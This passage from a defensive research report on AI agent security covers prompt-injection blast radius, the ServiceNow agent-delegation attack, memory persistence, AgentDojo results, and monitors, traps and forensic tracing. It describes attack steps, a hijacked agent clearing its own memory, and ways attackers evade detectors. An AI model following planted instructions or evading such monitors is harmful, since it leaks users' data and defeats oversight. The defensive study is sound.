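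An agent can have the right tools and still have too much access, as the support assistant did with its file search. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives another example, from the AgentDojo test tasks. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and update a standing rent payment. The notice contains a planted instruction to redirect a different standing payment to the attacker. Both actions use the same tool, so a control that checks only the tool's name has to allow both or block both.

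If the model ignores the planted instruction, the attack success rate is zero, but the permission to redirect the payment remains. A later attack could still use it. Sharma and colleagues therefore present a defence with calls that the task does not need and record which ones it would allow. They weight each call $c$ by its possible harm $w(c)$:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{total weight of unneeded calls allowed}}{\text{total weight of unneeded calls offered}}$$

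A reversible read of the user's own data has a weight of 1, and a reversible action that affects someone else has a weight of 3. An irreversible action has a weight of 9 if it affects only the user, and 27 if it affects someone else or moves money.

Suppose a test of the support assistant's controls includes ten unneeded reads, each with a weight of 1, and two unneeded emails to strangers, each with a weight of 27. The total weight is 10 × 1 + 2 × 27 = 64. Controls that allow all ten reads but neither email have a leakage of 10/64, or 16 percent. Controls that block every read but allow one email have a leakage of 27/64, or 42 percent. This ranking depends on the weights, which are a judgement about harm, but a plain count would rate the second set of controls as much safer because it allows one unneeded action instead of ten.

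Sharma and colleagues tested five defences on AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks and found wide differences in leakage. Two defences had leakage scores within 0.009 of each other, but the one with slightly lower leakage let the agent complete 37 percentage points more of its tasks. At least in that comparison, the extra usefulness did not require broader access.

### The reach of one integration: Salesloft Drift

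A theft in August 2025 shows how much data a single integration's credentials can expose. Salesloft's Drift, which provides an AI chat agent for corporate websites, held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. These tokens allow one service to act in another without the user's password.

The Salesloft Drift attackers stole credentials, so they did not need to mislead the chat agent's model through prompt injection. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm MWE, reports that Salesloft confirmed intruders had entered its development platform between March and June 2025 and stolen the tokens.

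The attackers used the tokens to copy Salesforce data between 8 and 18 August. Google's threat intelligence group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were genuine, and Krebs on Security (2025) reports Google's finding that the thefts involved no vulnerability in Salesforce.

The attackers also wanted credentials for other systems. ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that they copied support cases, accounts, user records and sales opportunities, and sought access keys for Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data platform. A customer who had pasted a cloud key into a support case could have lost control of that cloud account. Wiz, a cloud security company, reports that on 9 August the attackers also read a small number of Google Workspace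 mailboxes through Drift's email integration. It advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

A hijacked chat agent would probably have reached less data than the thieves did, because an agent can make only the calls its tools offer, while someone holding the token can query Salesforce directly. The case is therefore better evidence of how much data one integration's credentials can expose than of how much an attacker would get through a typical prompt injection.

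### Delegation between agents

An agent with few permissions can cause serious harm if it can call on a more powerful one. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* describes a text message that instructs the agent reading it to have a settings agent uninstall Slack, the workplace chat program. The message agent can't uninstall anything itself, but it can pass the request to the settings agent, which can.

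AppOmni, a security company, demonstrated this in 2025 on Now Assist, the AI product of ServiceNow, whose platform many companies use for support tickets and internal records. Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents for an administrator. One read and categorised tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. The attack worked as follows:

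1. Costello used an account that could create tickets but not read other people's. He filed a ticket that told any agent reading it to copy the text of a restricted ticket into this one, with help from other agents if necessary.
2. The administrator had the first agent process the new ticket.
3. That agent could not do the copying, so ServiceNow's software found the record-management agent and gave it the job.
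4. The record-management agent ran with the administrator's rights. It read the restricted ticket and copied its text into Costello's.
5. Costello opened his own ticket and read the restricted text.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

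ServiceNow told Costello that the system had behaved as intended, and it updated its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour was alarming because it was the expected result of certain default settings rather than a bug. By default, ServiceNow put agents published to the same channel on one team and let them find each other. The company was right that the system behaved as intended, since neither agent exceeded the administrator's rights. But the administrator had asked only for a ticket to be processed, and the intended design gave an outsider's text far too much power.

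The attack also needed tools that ran without human approval, so it would not have worked in every ServiceNow installation. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but ServiceNow's confirmation supports its account of the behaviour.

The restricted text reached Costello without an email or a web request, because the agent wrote it where he could read it. A count of the ways data can leak therefore has to include writes to tickets, shared documents and any other place an attacker can open.

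### Persistence through memory

Memory can combine the permissions of separate sessions. Suppose the support assistant reads a hostile ticket on Monday, in a session without access to private data, and saves an instruction from it as a customer preference. On Thursday an employee uses the assistant to search files and send mail, in a session that no outside text is supposed to enter. Each session appears to satisfy the Rule of Two. But the assistant loads Monday's instruction on Thursday, so Thursday's session contains the attacker's text and can also read private data and send mail.

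Meta's rule allows an agent to start a new session with a fresh context, but the context isn't fresh if it includes saved memory. To apply the rule, the software would have to treat anything the agent saved after reading untrusted text as untrusted. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) lists contaminated memory among the main ways a compromised agent can do lasting damage.

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, measured how often an attack by a hostile MCP server lasted into later sessions. The server used sampling, a feature that lets a server send a prompt to the host's model. The attack persisted in 31.7 percent of cases with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38.2 percent with GPT-4o and 44.6 percent with Llama 3.1 70B. All three models are from 2024, and the attack requires control of a connected server, so these rates are weak evidence of how a planted ticket would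 affect a current model.

### Speed

A hijacked agent can steal data before anyone reads an alert. In the run on ticket 4182, the agent sent the prices 62 seconds after reading the ticket. Zhao and colleagues note that in automatic mode, a whole attack can run without anyone reviewing any of its steps.

Speed does not enlarge the blast radius, but it determines how much of it an attacker can use before someone intervenes. If an agent makes $q$ searches a minute, each returning $k$ new documents, and the company stops it after $T$ minutes, then:

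$$\text{documents taken} \le \min(|R|,\; q \times k \times T)$$

Here $|R|$ is the number of documents within reach. At six searches a minute and 20 documents per search, an attacker could take up to 3,600 documents in half an hour, or 600 if the company reacted in five minutes. A quick reaction helps much less when the attacker wants one particular document. The contract prices went out in a single email, so stopping the assistant two minutes later would not have protected them.

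### Experiments that vary the number of tools

It seems obvious that connecting more tools makes a successful attack more likely, but few experiments have tested this, and the results are mixed. Maloyan and Namiot connected agents to between one and five MCP servers, with one server always under the attacker's control. The servers in their study handled files, code repositories, databases and Slack messages, and the models were the same three as in the sampling test. They also measured how often a successful attack spread to the other servers' operations:

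| Connected servers | Attack success | Spread to other servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | Not applicable |
| 2 | 58.4% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 72.4% |

The number of hostile servers stayed the same, so it can't explain the increase. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the increase to the added opportunities for one server's output to influence calls to another. Each extra server reduced the share of failed attacks by about a fifth, from 52.2 percent with one server to 21.7 percent with five. The risk rose steadily, but much more slowly than the number of paths.

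In a related test, they blocked all data flow between servers. Attack success fell from 61.3 to 8.7 percent, which supports their explanation, but task completion also fell, from 94.2 to 61.8 percent.

The figures by server count may be unreliable because the table does not give the number of runs or margins of error. The result for one server is also the same as the study's general rate for instructions planted in retrieved content, so it may not come from a separate test. Newer models might start from a much lower rate, and it is unknown whether extra servers would raise that rate by a similar proportion.

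Additional tools can also make an attack harder. *SEAL* (2026) tested attacks that plant text in a tool's description. Software tuned the text so that a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, would follow it. Text tuned for a set of three tools still worked moderately well with four or five, but much less well with larger sets and never with 20. When the researchers included larger sets in the tuning, the success rate with 20 tools rose from 0 to 66.67 percent. A large set of tools may therefore stop an attacker who doesn't know which tools the agent has, but it offers much less protection against one who can prepare for a set of that size.

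One of the two experiments varied servers and the other varied tools, but neither measured how much data a successful attack could reach. A company has to rely on its own list of permissions to determine that. The list shows what a hijacked agent could take or change, but not how likely an attack is to succeed.

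## How well abuse can be detected while it happens

Even a company that knows what a hijacked agent could access has to notice the hijacking in time to stop it. Monitoring software can compare each tool call with the agent's past behaviour, to see whether the call is familiar, or with the user's request, to see whether the task needs it. It can also plant a trap, such as a fake password that no legitimate task would use, and raise an alarm when a call uses it.

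### The AgentDojo benchmark

Many studies of these detectors use AgentDojo. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, created four simulated settings with working tools and invented data, then paired every user task in a setting with every attacker goal there:

| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs | Example of an attacker goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 | Email a security code to the attacker |
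| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 | Transfer as much money as possible |

The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 629 attacks. The attacker's text appears in places where a stranger could put it, such as the body of an email or the description of a calendar event. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a later version with more than 900 pairs of user tasks and attacks.

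After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to determine whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were completed. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. The benchmark reports how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

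The averages depend heavily on the mix of tasks. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded 92 percent of the time in the Slack setting, where attackers control much of the text the tools return. Attacks never achieved one travel goal, which required the agent to both book an expensive hotel and email out personal data.

### Checking each call against the request

Shavit used AgentDojo to test the plan-based check that would have blocked the planted email in the networking-event example. It works like this:

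1. The planning model, GPT-5.2, receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the full list of tools, but no tool results, so planted text cannot add anything to the plan.
2. The model writes a plan with the steps of the task, the tools each step may use, any argument values that the request itself fixes, and any necessary order. The average plan allows 4.1 tools, out of the 11 to 28 available.
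3. Each time the agent makes a call, ordinary code looks for a step in the plan that allows it.
4. The code blocks the call if its tool is missing from the plan or if an earlier step is unfinished. If only the arguments are wrong, it flags the call for review.

Let $F$ be the set of steps whose preceding steps are complete, $\Lambda(v)$ the tools that step $v$ allows, and $\Pi_v(a)$ a test that is true when the arguments $a$ are within that step's limits. A call to tool $t$ with arguments $a$ passes these checks if:

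$$\exists v \in F: \; t \in \Lambda(v) \text{ and } \Pi_v(a)$$

The code also flags a call that reuses values from a recently rejected one. Writing the plan takes a median of 3.6 seconds per task, but checking a call takes about 6 millionths of a second.

Shavit tested the check on logs of runs with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The attacker's text in these runs told the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. Shavit used 21 tasks for development and the other 76 for the results. The attacker had succeeded in 45.7 percent of the attacked runs of those 76 tasks.

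Some versions exempt tools that only read the user's own data, such as a mail search, because an attacker gains nothing until the agent sends or changes something. A hijacked run may begin with a harmless search, so the table reports attack success both at the first malicious call and at the first call that could do harm. The table counts blocked tasks as "flagged".

| Version of the check | Attack success, first malicious call | Attack success, harmful step | Harmless tasks flagged | Harmless tasks blocked |
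|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools only | 10.2% | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 5.5% | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 3.3% | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, own-data reads exempt | 13.4% | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |
| Tools, arguments and order, own-data reads exempt | 11.4% | 2.0% | 31.6% | 23.2% |

The full check cut the attack success rate from 45.7 to 3.3 percent, but it flagged 40 percent of harmless tasks. Checking the list of tools provided most of the protection. Checking their order added little and blocked many harmless tasks, because agents often take the right steps in an unexpected order.

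Shavit prefers the simpler version, which ignores order and exempts reads of the user's own data. It blocked 8.8 percent of harmless tasks, and 4.3 percent of attacks succeeded, measured at the harmful step. But the 4.3 percent applies only if someone also holds back the flagged calls, and 25.4 percent of harmless tasks had at least one flag. If the company let those calls run, the list of tools would be the only remaining defense, and close to 9.6 percent of attacks would succeed.

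A second model can do part of the reviewing. Shavit gave GPT-5.2 each flagged call with the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but no tool results, so text planted in a document could reach the reviewer only if the agent had copied that text into a call. In the leaner version, GPT-5.2 cleared 7 of 28 harmless calls and none of 226 harmful ones. In a subset of the results, the review lowered the share of harmless tasks with a flag from 27.6 to 21.1 percent. Each review took about 3.6 seconds.

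The exemption has to be narrow. When Shavit also exempted the tool that opens web pages, attack success at the harmful step in the full check rose from 2.0 to 5.8 percent, because that tool can send data out.

A much simpler defence came close to these results. AgentDojo includes a filter that has the agent's own model choose the tools it needs before it reads any data, then removes the rest. With this filter, on the same 76 tasks, attacks succeeded 6.5 percent of the time and the agent completed 69.7 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 67.1 percent with no defence. Shavit does not claim to have beaten the filter, because the filter's figures come from complete runs and the plan-based figures come from replayed logs.

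The filter and the plan can both miss an attack that needs only the tools the user's task requires. Debenedetti and colleagues found that 17 percent of their attacks were of this kind. Ticket 4182 is another example, and the hijacked run could pass even the full check because the request doesn't specify which files to search or what to write.

AgentDojo also includes a classifier that scans tool results for planted instructions and stops the agent when it finds any. It cut attack success to 7.9 percent, but the agent completed only 42.1 percent of harmless tasks. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) tested two such classifiers in several languages. One caught 44.6 percent of English attacks and flagged 97.5 percent of harmless text in Kurdish. The other raised no false alarms but caught only about 1 percent of attacks in any language.

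### A hijacked agent and a different person

Shavit also compared the plan-based check with detectors of unusual behaviour. AgentDojo runs are only a few calls long, too short to show anyone's habits, so Shavit joined workspace tasks into sessions of 20 to 30 tasks, or about 51 calls. Twelve invented users each had a typical mix of tasks and pace.

The behavioural detectors summarise the last 20 calls as a list of numbers $\varphi$, covering how often each tool appears, how much its arguments vary and how the calls are spaced in time. They then measure how far this list is from normal:

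$$D(\varphi) = \sqrt{(\varphi - \mu)^{\mathsf{T}} (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (\varphi - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the usual value of the list, and $\Sigma$ describes how its numbers normally vary together, so a change counts more in a measure that is usually steady. The term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable when there is little data. One detector learned what was normal from earlier in the same session, and another from the user's previous sessions.

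In some sessions, Shavit replaced one or two tasks with hijacked runs. In others, a different person took over partway through, either abruptly or by a gradual change in the mix of tasks. These are the shares of the attacker's calls that each detector caught at a false-positive rate of 5 percent:

| Compared with | Hijacked agent | Abrupt takeover | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 76.2% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
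| Earlier calls in the session | 11.4% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| The user's previous sessions | 7.2% | 24.2% | 12.8% |
| Previous sessions, plus fit with the request | 12.1% | 19.5% | 9.1% |

The plan-based check was by far the best at catching hijacked calls, but when someone else took over from the user, it caught 5 percent, no more than random flagging would. The software draws up the plans from the new person's own requests, so that person's calls fit them, as a dishonest insider's calls do.

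Behavioural detectors, by contrast, can easily miss a hijacked agent, because it may make only one or two malicious calls, which hardly change a summary of the last 20. A person who has taken over makes many calls, and their different habits gradually change the summary. Even so, the best behavioural detector missed about three-quarters of these calls. In shorter sessions of about 20 calls, the detector that learned only from the current session performed close to chance.

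A company worried about both hijacked agents and stolen accounts would need both kinds of detector, because neither can replace the other. Detecting stolen accounts remains mostly unsolved in these results.

### How far the replayed logs can be trusted

Shavit works for Silverfort, a security company, and the study is a preprint from November 2026. It reports several results that are unfavourable to its own method, including the tool filter's strong performance. Its main weakness is that it tested the check only in replays, never alongside a live agent. In a replay, an attack ends when the check flags a call, but a live agent might try another way to reach the attacker's goal. A replay also counts a harmless task as failed if the check blocks one call, though a live agent might find another way to finish it.

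The attacks were not designed to defeat the check. An attacker who knew about it could request only actions that the likely plan would allow, or put persuasive text in a call's arguments to influence the reviewing model. The sessions with different users were synthetic, and real users' habits may be more or less distinctive. Shavit began measuring attack success at the harmful step after seeing that exempting reads changed which call came first, so another study should confirm the leaner version's advantage.

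The 20 runs in which GPT-5.2 never followed the planted instruction were a pilot for a live test, covering ten tasks with two attacks each. The planted text reached the model every time, but no attack succeeded, so Shavit did not test the check. If the runs were independent, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 14 percent. But the result suggests that the 45.7 percent starting rate reflects an older agent that was easier to mislead. The check may be more useful with some of the open-weight models in Gray Swan's tracker, which still follow planted text far more often.

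### Why most alarms would be false

A detector that catches 76 percent of hijacked calls may still raise alarms that are nearly worthless. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains that in ordinary computer networks, when attacks are rare, even a small error rate on the huge volume of harmless activity produces far more false alarms than real ones.

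Let $p$ be the share of calls that are malicious, $d$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ its false-positive rate. The chance that an alarm is real is:

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a large company's agents make 1,000,000 calls a day and 100 of them are malicious. At Shavit's rates, the detector catches 76 of the malicious calls. It also flags 5 percent of the 999,900 harmless calls, which is 49,995 false alarms. Only about one in 660 alarms is real.

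For half the alarms to be real, there must be as many true alarms as false ones. That requires $(1-p)f = pd$, so:

$$f = \frac{p\,d}{1-p} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.76}{0.9999} \approx 0.000076$$

The false-positive rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.0076 percent, a reduction by a factor of more than 650. With detection fixed at 76 percent, the figures are:

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
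|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 76 | 0.15% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 76 | 0.75% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 76 | 7.1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 76 | 43% |
| 0.0076% | 76 | 76 | 50% |

If the detector caught all 100 malicious calls but still flagged 5 percent of harmless ones, the share of alarms that were real would rise to only 0.2 percent. The second model in Shavit's study cleared a quarter of the flagged harmless calls in the leaner version, and the same proportion here would still leave about 37,500 false alarms.

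The company could raise an alarm only when two detectors agree. If each detector flagged 5 percent of harmless calls and their errors were independent, only 0.25 percent of harmless calls would trigger an alarm. But pairing the plan-based check with the best behavioural detector of hijacking would cut detection to about 9 percent (0.762 × 0.121), and the false-positive rate would still be more than 30 times the original target.

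*Detecting Shadow AI* estimates that a false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes to handle. At three minutes each, 50,000 alarms a day would take 2,500 hours, the work of more than 300 people. If the company instead blocked flagged calls automatically, its employees would face about 50,000 wrongly blocked calls a day. A false-alarm rate of 5 percent may also be optimistic, because Shavit's leaner check flagged 9.7 percent of harmless calls across the four AgentDojo settings.

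Axelsson's example was a small network that produced 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of only 0.001 percent, about a third of its alarms would be false. Drawing on studies of people who monitor power stations and factories, Axelsson judged that most of them would have stopped trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false. At the time, nobody had run such experiments with computer security staff.

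The calculation depends on how common attacks are, and the figure of 100 in a million is an assumption. It also treats each call separately. Axelsson noted that the use of a stolen account may leave many more traces than a quick intrusion, which gives a detector more evidence to combine. The attack on ticket 4182 needed only one file search and one email, so a detector would have little evidence to combine.

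### Do fixed workflows make behaviour easier to check?

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from using past behaviour to detect abuse than Shavit found. It describes a detector built for two agents with fixed routines, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that handles purchase requests. From records of normal runs, the detector extracts the orders in which tools are called, and a language model writes rules about when each action makes sense. A new run has to follow a known order and satisfy the rules. For example, the hospital agent should send a patient with knee pain to orthopaedics.

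Liu and colleagues tested it on malicious runs with unfamiliar sequences of calls and on runs with a familiar sequence but the wrong content, such as back pain leading to psychiatry. The best overall results for the hospital agent used DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying model. The last column follows from the precision and accuracy figures that Liu and colleagues report:

| Agent | Unfamiliar sequences caught | Familiar sequences with wrong content caught | Harmless runs flagged |
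|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 141 of 150 | 148 of 150 | About 3% |
| Purchasing | 150 of 150 | 130 of 150 | About 7% |

The detector caught 93 to 96 percent of abnormal runs, while Shavit's behavioural detectors caught only 7 to 12 percent of hijacked calls. The fixed workflows could explain the gap, because any departure is easy to see when an agent always works in the same order.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports part of that explanation. When they removed the learned structure from the hospital detector, it still caught 90 percent of abnormal runs but, judging by the reported scores, also flagged about half of the harmless ones. The stable routine seems to have helped mainly by keeping false alarms down.

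The learned structure and rules cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3 without them caught 78 percent of the abnormal hospital runs and flagged about 5 percent of the harmless ones. The model could read the contents of each call, while Shavit's behavioural detectors used only tool frequency, variation in arguments and timing. The test cases may also have been easy, since a mismatch between back pain and psychiatry is obvious to anyone who reads the call.

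*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested more directly whether learned detectors depend on familiar tasks. It measured how often a detector rated a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. A detector that used only tool names, a numerical code for the arguments and the length of the results scored 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, but 0.640 on new tasks. With the text of the arguments and results, the scores were 0.992 on familiar tasks and 0.891 on new ones.

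New tasks made both detectors worse, and reading the content helped in both cases. This is consistent with the view that TraceAegis benefited from fixed workflows and access to the content. A better test would be to run TraceAegis on an agent with open-ended tasks, which none of these studies did. In Zavrak's data, all the attacked sessions came from one model while the harmless ones came from eight, so the detectors may partly have learned to recognise the model. Zavrak's detector also needs a complete session, so it is better suited to investigating attacks than to stopping them.

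Liu and colleagues also tested their detector on a company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. That agent followed a fixed five-stage routine too. The detector caught 132 of 140 planted changes to the sequence of steps, but they did not report how many of the agent's harmless runs it flagged.

The false-positive rates of 3 and 7 percent are still far too high for rare attacks. Half the runs in the main test were abnormal, and about 97 percent of the hospital detector's alarms were correct. If only one run in 10,000 were abnormal, about 0.3 percent of its alarms would be correct. A detector could not use the order of the tools to tell the two versions of ticket 4182 apart, because the support assistant used them in the same order in both. A rule that linked refund tickets to refund policies might have caught the search for a contract, provided the detector could read the search terms.

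### Fake tools and fake passwords

Traps could raise far fewer false alarms, because honest users have no reason to touch them. *Optional Traps* (2026) traces the idea to honeypots, which are systems with no real purpose, and honeytokens, which are fake data such as decoy passwords. It also notes that few studies compare systems that have traps with systems that have the same other protections but no traps, so it is hard to know how much the traps add.

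Rassul and Rashid's AgentShield combines two kinds of trap with an ordinary restriction:

- Three fake tools, with names such as "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server", appear in the agent's list and return only an error.
- Five fake credentials, including an API key and an administrator's password, are in the agent's environment, and software looks for them in every outgoing call.
- A list of approved values limits where the agent can send money, email or web requests.

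Rassul and Rashid tested AgentShield in AgentDojo's four settings with attacks in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish. AgentShield raised an alarm in 26 to 37 percent of all attempts, depending on the model, but most of the other attempts failed because the model ignored the planted text. Of the attacks they counted as successful, it caught 117 of 129 (90.7 percent) on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. These counts need some caution because they also report elsewhere that no attack on GPT-5-mini succeeded in 512 runs without a defence. The 125 cases may include runs where the agent started to follow the attacker but did not reach the goal.

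The list of approved values raised most of the alarms. It raised 120 on GPT-4o-mini and 127 on GPT-5-mini, while the fake tools raised 15 and 59. On Llama 3.3, the fake tools never raised an alarm. The fake credentials caught nothing in the standard tests because the agents had no reason to open the places where they were stored, but they did catch attacks that specifically sought credentials. The high detection rate is therefore mainly evidence for restricting destinations, and to a lesser extent for using fake tools.

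AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 harmless runs on GPT-4o-mini, which were five repetitions of the same 97 tasks. The true rate could still be as high as 0.79 percent. A company would need about 39,000 independent harmless runs without a false alarm to show with similar confidence that the rate is below the 0.0076 percent from the earlier calculation. The list of approved values could also cause more trouble in practice than in a benchmark, because benchmark designers know every legitimate recipient in advance, while a support assistant has to write to new customers every day.

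Rassul and Rashid also tested attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, some with full knowledge of all three parts. AgentShield caught all 43 that succeeded on GPT-4o-mini, and none succeeded on GPT-5-mini. It missed 5 of 17 successful attacks on Llama 3.3 and 2 of 24 on DeepSeek-V3. It missed the Llama attacks because the model had added spaces to a bank account number, which no longer matched the format AgentShield checked for. On DeepSeek, the agent put stolen credentials into a field that AgentShield did not check.

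Some of the attacks told the agent that a particular tool was a trap, but agents still called the fake tools 87 times across the four models. Rassul and Rashid wrote these attacks by hand, and did not test software that automatically searches for ways around the defence. They cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to each of 12 other defences got past them more than 90 percent of the time.

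AgentShield cannot catch an attacker who uses only real tools and approved recipients, as Rassul and Rashid acknowledge. The customer behind ticket 4182 is such an attacker, because the support assistant is supposed to write to that customer's address. If the software checked outgoing mail for a fake password planted in the company's files, it might expose someone who told the assistant to collect every credential it could find. Opening the file with the fake password should not raise an alarm, because the assistant's broad searches could return that file during honest work. An attacker who wanted only one client's prices would not need to open it.

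## Reconstructing an incident from the records

Suppose another client complains that a competitor has its contract prices, and the company traces the leak to the email about ticket 4182. The company now knows of one harmful call, but it still has to find out where the hostile text entered, which other calls that text caused, and what the assistant read or sent as a result. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) separates detection, which raises an alert, from the later work of searching the audit logs for the full extent of the attack.

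### Harmful calls among ordinary ones

In ticket 4182, an investigator with full records could trace the prices in the email back to the contract, and the other client's name in the search terms back to the ticket.

Many attacks leave no such trail. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to download a software release from a website and upload it to a GitHub repository. The release page contains planted instructions. The agent does the user's task, but it also registers the attacker's access key, fetches the user's emails, verifies the GitHub account and clears its own working memory. In the log, these four calls are mixed in with the legitimate ones.

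If the cleared memory prompts the investigation, the investigator urgently needs to find the key, because the attacker can use it until someone revokes it. But the calls that fetch the emails and clear the memory take no parameters, so no shared value connects them to the key. The calls are related only because the same planted text led the agent to make them. Gaps in the logs make this connection even harder to trace. *SherAgent* (2026), which draws on work with a large company's security centre, found that conventional methods of tracing dependencies fail on fragmented audit logs.

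### How AgentTracer works

AgentTracer applies the idea behind Shavit's plan-based check after the event. It looks for calls that depart from the user's request, and it uses the agent's recorded reasoning to connect them. For ticket 4182, it would work like this:

1. The investigator supplies the suspicious call, here the email. AgentTracer searches the log for matching calls, newest first, and keeps the records between each match and the nearest earlier user request. For this email, the request is "Please answer ticket 4182."
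2. A language model reads the agent's reasoning and extracts each decision, including the material the agent relied on and the action it intended. AgentTracer matches the decision to a successful call, then draws an arrow from that material to whatever the call produced. One arrow runs from the ticket to the contract, and another from the contract to the email.
3. AgentTracer expands the request into a set of permitted steps, using general rules for 11 classes of operation, such as reading, deleting and sending. Sending a report, for example, may first require finding and reading it.
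4. It compares each decision with those steps. Searching the files is a permitted action, but another client's contract is the wrong target.
5. Starting from the email, it follows the arrows that depart from the request backwards until they run out. If the trail begins at outside text, AgentTracer reports an injection and gives the log line where that text entered the context. If it begins anywhere else, AgentTracer does not blame an injection, since the agent may simply have made a mistake.

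Step 4 covers three things: the action, its target, and any constraint such as an amount or a required confirmation. Let $P_A$, $P_T$ and $P_C$ be the results of those checks for decision $r$ against permitted step $f$. The decision fits the request if at least one step produces no violation:

$$\exists f \; \forall d \in \{A, T, C\}: \; P_d(r, f) \neq \text{violated}$$

It is hard to decide how much authority a request gives to a document. If a user writes "pay the bill in bill.txt", AgentTracer lets the file supply the payee and the amount, but not a new task. Ticket 4182 is less clear, because the customer chooses the question. If AgentTracer let the ticket's text determine which files to search, it would find no departure from the user's request and report no attack.

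### The test and its assumptions

Yao and colleagues collected logs of successful attacks from two sets of test tasks, AgentDyn and InjecAgent. They mixed these with five months of ordinary logs containing 1,800 user requests and 9,000 background calls, then used AgentTracer to trace 300 attacks from each set. It found the exact entry point in 93.33 percent of the AgentDyn attacks and 95.00 percent of the InjecAgent ones. Path precision, the share of the calls it reported that belonged to the attack, averaged 93.56 percent. It recovered about 90 percent of the malicious calls, and if one of the missing calls registered a key, the attacker keeps their access.

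The background calls probably added little difficulty, because step 1 discards most of them. In a separate test on 100 attacks, the normal version located 91 percent of entry points. A version that had a model read the entire history located 89 percent and used 51 percent more tokens. Separating the calls within one run is harder. On 100 runs without an attack, AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate arrows (3.5 percent) as departures. Another 25 arrows were real departures that the agents had made on their own.

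The method assumes that someone has already found a suspicious call, that nobody has altered the log, and that the log contains the agent's reasoning. It also covers only attacks that show up as tool calls. If the agent runs a malicious program, the program's actions may never appear in the agent's log. Tracing text stored in memory also requires searching earlier sessions. Yao and colleagues tried the method on 45 cases and located more than 85 percent of the entry points, but they considered the sample too small for a general conclusion.

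### Scoring the context or running the task again

Contribution scoring estimates how strongly each passage in the context influenced a chosen tool call. It could connect the release page with the cleared memory. But a score for one call doesn't identify the other calls or put them in order, so the investigator might still miss the key.

Another approach is to remove a passage, run the task again and see whether the harmful call disappears. The effect of passage $c$ is the difference between two probabilities:

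$$\text{effect}(c) = P(\text{call} \mid \text{full context}) - P(\text{call} \mid \text{context without } c)$$

Removing a legitimate passage can also change what the agent does, so this method can wrongly flag legitimate passages. Yao and colleagues compared AgentTracer, on the same 100 attacks, with two methods they put in this group, two that trace dependencies, and others. They did not include a contribution-scoring method.

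| Method | Approach | Entry points found | Malicious calls recovered | Path precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTracer | Compares decisions with the request | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| AgentArmor | Traces dependencies | 76% | 94% | 54% |
| Agent-BOM | Traces dependencies | 43% | 51% | 46% |
| ARGUS | Removes or replaces context | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| NeuroTaint | Removes or replaces context | 40% | 48% | 91% |
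| Codex | A general-purpose agent reads the log | 70% | 46% | 51% |

AgentArmor recovered more of the malicious calls, but nearly half of what it reported was unrelated. Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some of the competing methods from their published descriptions, so the original versions might do better.

Rerunning a task also can't show what caused the original behaviour if that behaviour doesn't recur. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had one case suitable for a removal test. The harmful action did not recur in two runs without the suspect text, but it did not recur in two runs with the text either, so the test could not show whether the text had any effect.

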